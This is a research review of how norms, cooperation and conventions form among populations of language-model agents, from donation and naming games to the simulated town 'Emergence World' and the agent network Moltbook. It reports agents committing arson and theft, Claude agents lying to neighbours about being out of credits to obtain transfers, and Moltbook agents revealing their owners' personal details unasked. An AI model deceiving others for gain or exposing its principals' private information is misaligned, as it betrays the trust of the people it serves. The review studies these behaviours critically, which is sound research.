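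When agents could punish a recipient by spending units to remove twice as many from it, populations of Claude agents earned more. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, while Gemini agents did so in 14% and ended up much poorer.

It is unclear how much of the change between generations came from selection. New agents rewrite the strategies they read, and if a model tends to make strategies a little more generous with each rewrite, donations will rise even if the survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors and new GPT-4o agents less so. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises the same problem and adds a neutral condition, in which strategies pass from one generation to the next without selection.

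Cooperation declined among GPT-4o agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, but the model can sustain it under other conditions. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network, with strategies written in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation persisted over 100 generations in all three languages, though its stability depended on the language and the shape of the network. Repeated games let an agent retaliate against the partner that exploited it, which was impossible in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment.

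### How a population agrees on a name

Conventions are an easier problem, because everyone benefits from agreeing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired 24 agents at random. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents could see their own last five encounters and did not know that they belonged to a larger population. With three of the four models, the population agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2 populations took longer.

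Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first move. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 began almost evenly split. But after two failed encounters, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This bias would not show up in a test of an agent's first choice, but a few such encounters were enough to tilt the whole population towards M.

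Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the losing letter, much as earlier experimenters had added fixed tit-for-tat players to a group of learners. Llama 3 populations that had settled on the weaker letter needed only 2% committed agents to overturn the convention, while Llama 2 populations needed as many as 67%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

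Population size also affects how predictable the result is. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines when agreement results from chance rather than a shared bias, and finds that chance matters less in larger populations. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement chooses the same word. This size ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

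One objection is that the models recognise the naming game from their training data and repeat its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that an agent following a memorised solution should stick to an established convention, so a small minority should not be able to overturn it. Memorisation also would not explain why different models favour different letters.

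### Do the payoffs decide the outcome?

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, object more generally that in most of these experiments the researchers tell the agents what is at stake. Agents in the naming game are told the rewards for matching and instructed to maximise their points, and Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to end up with as many units as possible. Formal models already predict that agents with such goals will form conventions or cooperate under the right conditions. The experiments therefore show that language models can sustain norms when someone gives them a reason to, but provide little evidence about the norms they would form by themselves.

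Experiments with people also specify payoffs, but we know a lot about what people value outside the laboratory. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" that also tries to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim comes with a score, so nobody can use a payoff table to work out how a large group of such agents would come to treat one another.

Stakes can come from the prompt, or a model can pick them up in training and act as if something mattered to it. For example, models sometimes give up a correct answer when simulated participants all give the same wrong one, although the prompt offers no reward for agreeing.

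The same payoffs produce different outcomes with different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o moved in opposite directions in an identical donation game. When Vallinder and Hughes changed the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3, each model behaved much as before. In Huynh and colleagues' game, average contributions at zero risk ranged from 0 to 37 units, although every player's best choice under the payoffs was to contribute nothing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different developers have become more alike in competitive play but still differ in how they cooperate.

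This reply refutes the strongest version of the objection, that payoffs alone decide the outcome. But self-interest conflicts with the common good under all three of Vallinder and Hughes's multipliers, so their test does not show that payoffs are unimportant. Models can also behave differently even if they treat the same things as valuable. The difference could come from arithmetic, or from a habit tied to the round number, as with Qwen's missing last payment.

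Anagnou and Salge propose comparing the same situation with and without an explicit payoff to find out which habits the models already have. Huynh and colleagues' experiment is close to this comparison, because their standard prompt described the payoffs but set no goal. When an instruction that only their own cash mattered was added, Claude and Gemini stopped paying at zero risk, so the goal changed part of their habitual behaviour. At a risk of 10%, they kept to the even split with or without that instruction.

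## Long-running societies of language-model agents

In most of the games between language-model agents, the prompt gave the value of every outcome and the match ended within a few dozen rounds. Researchers have also studied agents that live together for weeks, with memories, a wide choice of actions and no overall score. Norms have more time to form in such societies, but it is harder to tell why an agent behaves as it does, because its neighbours, opportunities and instructions can all vary at once.

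### A town with ten residents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Smallville, a well-known earlier simulation, covered at most a week and used a single model. The agents in the new town keep diaries, a record of events and notes on their relationships. Their energy falls constantly, and they die if it reaches zero. To recharge, they spend credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve grants. The agents can also propose laws, which take effect if 70% of them approve.

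The agents have more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, stealing credits and setting fire to buildings. The instructions describe all three acts as crimes, but the prompt also lists punching as a way to restore an agent's influence, one of four needs it has to maintain. The role of "conflict mediator" also includes provoking physical confrontations.

In four worlds, all ten agents ran on the same model. In the fifth, three ran on Gemini 3 Flash, three on Grok 4.1 Fast, two on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two on GPT-5-mini. The ten roles, the rules and the starting conditions were the same everywhere. The crime counts in the table come from the developer's own summary, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*:

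| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they neglected the actions they needed to survive and died within a week.

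Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report one run of each. The repeats showed the same overall pattern, so chance probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as that between Claude's 0 crimes and Gemini's 683. Models from the same developers also had distinct and fairly fixed habits in the collective-risk game. The models used for the town's residents were all chosen partly for their low price, and the developers' most capable models might behave differently.

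The Claude agents added 32 articles to their laws. On the first day they introduced a tax on inactivity and a rule that research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether the agents obeyed these laws, so the articles are evidence of written rules but not of norms. They also note that 98% of votes in the Claude world were in favour, which they interpret as rubber-stamping. The voting procedure may exaggerate the level of agreement. The proposer's support counted automatically and a proposal passed as soon as six others had voted for it, so up to three opponents might never have voted. The 58 proposals received 332 votes, or 5.7 each, which fits this explanation.

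### Normative drift

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms its neighbours follow, and not only on its model. They call this normative drift. As evidence, they compare each model's violation rate, the percentage of its agents' actions that were violent or criminal, in its own world and in the mixed one:

| Model | Agents in the mixed world | Rate in its own world | Rate in the mixed world |
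|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI highlights in its summary that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they shared a society with agents running on other models. This suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The company adds that it is not making causal claims about the models.

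The coercion consisted of three acts in 8,168 actions. Kade, one of the two Claude agents, committed all three in a single episode on day 10, threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice. Flora, a Gemini agent, had been setting fire to buildings for days, including Kade's home and the library, twice each. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations.

Kade may have been following the same rule in both worlds. Nobody burned anything down in the Claude world, so Kade had no reason to retaliate there, just as a tit-for-tat player never defects among steady cooperators. If Kade had adopted its neighbours' norms, it would probably have attacked others too, or kept attacking. Kade also had more opportunities to offend in the mixed world, where it took 4,122 actions, compared with 1,826 in the Claude world. If such episodes happened on average once every 4,122 actions in both worlds,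 there would be a 64% chance of seeing none in the Claude world.

The Grok agents' behaviour changed the most, and for the better. In the mixed world, the three agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. At the rate in their own world, they would have committed about 105. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the restraining influence of a mostly law-abiding majority. Most of their neighbours did behave well, since Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations.

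A lack of retaliation could explain Grok's improvement equally well. In the Grok world, an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back within the same minute. By the end of the first day, five agents had committed violations. Suppose, for illustration, that each violation among Grok agents provokes 0.9 more on average. A single punch then leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 violations in total, including the punch itself. Among neighbours who do not hit back, the Grok agents' violation rate would fall tenfold even if they were just as ready to start a fight.

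The roles differ too. Grok's rate in its own world is an average over all ten roles, but in the mixed world Grok agents played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Anchor, the conflict mediator, and Flora, the resource strategist, took part in the Grok world's first fights, but both ran on Gemini in the mixed world. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both worlds.

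Gemini's small decline means even less. Its three agents in the mixed world had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so their average depends heavily on how active each one was.

Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off, by which time seven of the ten agents had died, according to Emergence AI. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the levelling off might reflect restraint developing within the population, but the deaths are a simpler explanation, since they left fewer agents to commit crimes.

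Some of the counts also disagree. The company's figure for crimes in the mixed world is 352, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper attributes 28 arson attacks to Flora in one place and 56 in another. These discrepancies hardly affect the contrast between the Claude and Gemini worlds, but a difference as small as Gemini's 1.1 percentage points could easily depend on how the events are counted.

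### Lies in the world without crime

The Claude world had 18 confirmed deceptions, more than any other world. Akkil and colleagues found them by having a language model screen all 70,489 logged actions for deception, then checking each suspicious one against the town's records. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent one, while the ledger showed that it still had some. The table leaves out another 11 flagged messages, which came from two experiments in which Claude agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the others would react.

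The total overstates how often the agents tried to deceive, because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five deceptions. All 29 messages came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also survived the whole run, so they had far more time to lie than the Grok agents, who committed four confirmed deceptions in four days.

It is unclear whether lying was against the rules. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts but elsewhere say it broke no explicit rule, and the prompts they published label only violence, theft and arson as crimes. The Claude agents therefore obeyed every prohibition the prompt spelled out. Any norm against lying would have had to come from their training or from the agents themselves, and it did not reliably stop them from lying.

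Neither of the two Claude agents in the mixed world was responsible for any of its 12 confirmed deceptions. If living among badly behaved agents had made Claude agents worse in general, one would expect the opposite, though two agents are a small sample.

### A public network of agents

Moltbook is a public website, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts. It opened in late January 2026. More than two million agents registered within weeks, according to *Got a Secret?* (2026), but far fewer were ever active.

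The agents belong to people, who usually run them on their own computers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, take part in Moltbook. Every 30 minutes (every few hours before 5 February), the agent downloads a list of instructions from Moltbook and follows it step by step. It checks the feed and may comment on a post or write one of its own. The only rewards are votes and a reputation score based on them. Owners can write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

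Researchers soon disagreed about whether these agents had formed a society with norms.

#### Evidence for norms

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected over a million posts that 148,335 agents made in Moltbook's first month. For each of 189 communities with at least 100 posts, they clustered the posts by content. They then used a language model to judge whether the ten most typical posts in each cluster followed a clear norm. The model identified a clear norm in 406 of the 861 clusters, and 130 of the communities had at least one such cluster.

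Feng and colleagues also looked for enforcement. On 9 February, agents flooded the site with 356,389 automated posts that followed a protocol for minting a crypto token, 96% of all posts that day. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood, including 305 complaints. One agent objected that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of machine-readable text. Complaints also came from communities that the flood had not reached.

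Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found signs of enforcement in a smaller sample of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classified a post as instructional if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts met this criterion. Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to contain warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this".

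However, an agent replying to advice about running code is more likely to write "risky" whether or not it agrees with the advice. If it agreed and wrote about avoiding risky code, a keyword search would count its comment as a warning. Manik and Wang acknowledge that their method can miss context. They also could not tell whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

#### Evidence that agents do not adapt

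In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) followed individual agents over time. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour resulting from sustained interaction with other agents. Their data cover 290,251 posts up to 8 February.

To measure the effect of votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. A language model had turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they could calculate how far apart two groups of posts were. They then looked at the agent's next ten posts and calculated

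net progress = [d(next, worst) − d(now, worst)] − [d(next, best) − d(now, best)]

where d is the distance in meaning between two groups. If an agent writes about both chess and travel and only its chess posts earn votes, a shift towards chess makes the result positive. Across all agents, the results centred on zero and looked almost the same when Li, Li and Zhou randomly shuffled the votes within each group of ten.

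Commenting on a post had no measurable effect on an agent's later posts either. Its next 20 posts were on average no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20 had been. Agents did not move towards the average content of the site over time. Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential members or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts.

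Zerhoudi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 with data up to 9 March. They found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads and in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply. Agents gave only 1,084 downvotes across 6.7 million comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no evidence that agents enforced community norms.

### How far the studies conflict

The four studies use different samples and measures:

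| Study | Posts | Data up to | Comparison | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 | Early 2026 | Replies to posts with and without instructions | More warnings under instructions |
| Li, Li and Zhou | 290,251 | 8 February | The same agents before and after votes or comments | Almost no adaptation |
| Feng and colleagues | 1,044,201 | 28 February | Similar posts within communities; reactions to token posts | Shared patterns and some complaints |
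| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1,312,238 | 9 March | Threads, votes and instruction changes | Little exchange or enforcement |

Much of the disagreement is only apparent, because Feng and colleagues measured how similar posts were within a community, while Li, Li and Zhou measured whether agents changed. Agents that run on the same model and follow the same instructions can write similar posts without influencing one another. An agent could also read a community's posts before writing its first one, copy their style and never change again. Its posts would resemble the community's, but it would show no adaptation in Li, Li and Zhou's tests.

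The clusters don't have to be specific to one community either. Feng and colleagues judged each community separately, so the same pattern could count as a norm in many of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of the 863 communities they analysed covered nearly every topic, and that the chess community discussed everything except chess. Some of the 406 clusters also consist of token posts, which look alike because the token system requires a fixed format.

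The complaints are closer to enforcement, but they are rare, about 3 in every 10,000 posts in Feng and colleagues' data. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked mainly at votes, where such objections would not appear. Li, Li and Zhou's data end the day before the flood that prompted the complaints. The complaints were also separate posts, which the accounts producing the tokens may never have read, so they probably did not work as sanctions.

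The studies conflict over whether agents respond to approval. Feng and colleagues report a strong response. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60% among agents with the best reputations and about 35% among those with middling reputations. They conclude that success encourages agents to post more.

But agents that post more would score higher on this measure even if they ignored votes. If each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be its most popular, the expected share of its posts that come after the most popular one is (n − 1)/2n. This is 0 for an agent with one post, 33% for an agent with three and close to 50% for an agent with a hundred. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% when the site became busier in early February. If votes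 fell in a similar way, agents' most popular posts would tend to come early, which could push the share of posts that come after them above 50%.

Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts that matched their stated personality less closely after their most popular post. However, agents drifted from their stated personality over time anyway, and any agent that joined the token craze would have done so whether or not its earlier posts were popular.

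Li, Li and Zhou's test is better because shuffling the votes shows what the result would be if agents ignored them. But the agents may have had few votes to learn from, since more than half of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger sample received no upvotes. If most of an agent's ten posts have the same score, dividing them into best and worst is largely arbitrary, and even an agent that aimed for upvotes would show no progress.

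#### Influence within a thread

Agents may also react briefly to others without changing in the long run. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. *Got a Secret?* describes agents that disclosed more and more about their owners as a conversation went on, adding family and personal history that nobody had asked for. It argues that agents can be influenced by what they have just read without internalising a norm. Li, Li and Zhou would not have detected such effects, because they looked at an agent's own later posts and not at its replies.

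A lasting effect would require an agent to remember what happened. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory between sessions, whereas *When Agents Talk* lists a memory file among the files that define each agent. Agents probably differ in whether they have such memory. Even an agent with a good memory might learn little by watching. Newcomers in NormGym learned little from seeing others sanctioned.

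### Instructions from the platform

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour depends mostly on Moltbook's instruction files. They recovered 41 archived versions of these files and compared activity on the site before and after six changes. They conclude that hard constraints work, but that agents ignore general advice until it becomes an explicit step in their instructions.

Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. On 8 February, a new rule limited agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day. Average first-day activity fell from 32.9 actions to 4.0, but the limit cannot explain most of this drop. New agents made fewer than 0.4 comments on average, though the rule allowed 20, while their posts stayed at about 3.6, above the limit of 3. The token flood began the next day, and almost three times as many new agents joined after the change as before it.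 Many of these agents may have existed only to post tokens.

On 14 February, another rule banned crypto promotion in the largest community. Crypto posts there fell by 83%, but the published shares imply that other posts in the same community fell by about 79%. The ban may therefore have had little effect.

The best evidence that instructions matter comes from a redesign of the agents' instruction file around 1 March. The new file advised agents not to post merely because time had passed, but imposed no hard constraint, and the number of posts fell by 48%. It also told agents to make replying to comments on their own posts their first priority, yet the share of threads in which authors took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The data cover only a few days after this change, so a slower response remains possible.

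### What observation cannot settle

Even when an agent's behaviour changes, its posts do not show why. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), earlier work found that agents' behaviour depends mainly on the owner's personality file and changes readily when someone edits it. Agents with the necessary permission can edit the file themselves. An agent that becomes more hostile may have learned hostility from other agents, received new instructions from its owner or rewritten its own instructions.

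Some of the accounts on Moltbook may not have been language-model agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that anyone with an access key could post in the name of any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots showed posts that came from human marketing accounts or had never been on the site. Other accounts were probably simple scripts. The busiest long-lasting account in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for a language model to read a post and write a reply. A script cannot learn a norm, so counting scripts as agents makes agents as a group look less adaptable.

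Researchers also rarely know which model an agent uses, since only 1.5% of agents name one in their profiles. An owner can switch an agent to another model, and a developer can update a model that thousands of agents share. Such changes might make agents' posts more alike even if no agent influenced another.

There is also no control group, because nobody ran a second copy of each agent, with the same model and files, away from Moltbook. Agents choose what to read and comment on, and votes are not random. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention an experiment on a human website in which one randomly assigned upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Assigning votes at random on Moltbook could test whether approval changes what agents write.

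The samples also overlap, so the studies do not provide independent confirmation. Feng and colleagues combined ten sources, including the archive that Manik and Wang used. Most of the earlier collections listed in *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cover only the site's first days or weeks.

### Moltbook since March

The number of agents active each day peaked at 33,790 on 11 February and then declined. By 9 March, 92.7% of agents with at least five recorded actions had been silent for more than two days. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the site had meanwhile attracted interest from Meta.

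The Moltbook archive nevertheless continued to grow. The October 2026 revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. That is roughly three times as many posts and comments as Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected by March. As in human online communities, a few agents and posts account for much of the activity, and attention to a post fades with time. However, upvotes grow more slowly than the size of the discussion, which is not the case in human communities.

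Such patterns can arise without any agent changing its behaviour, so they do not settle the dispute about socialisation. None of the studies that tracked individual agents or looked for enforcement extends beyond the site's first six weeks.
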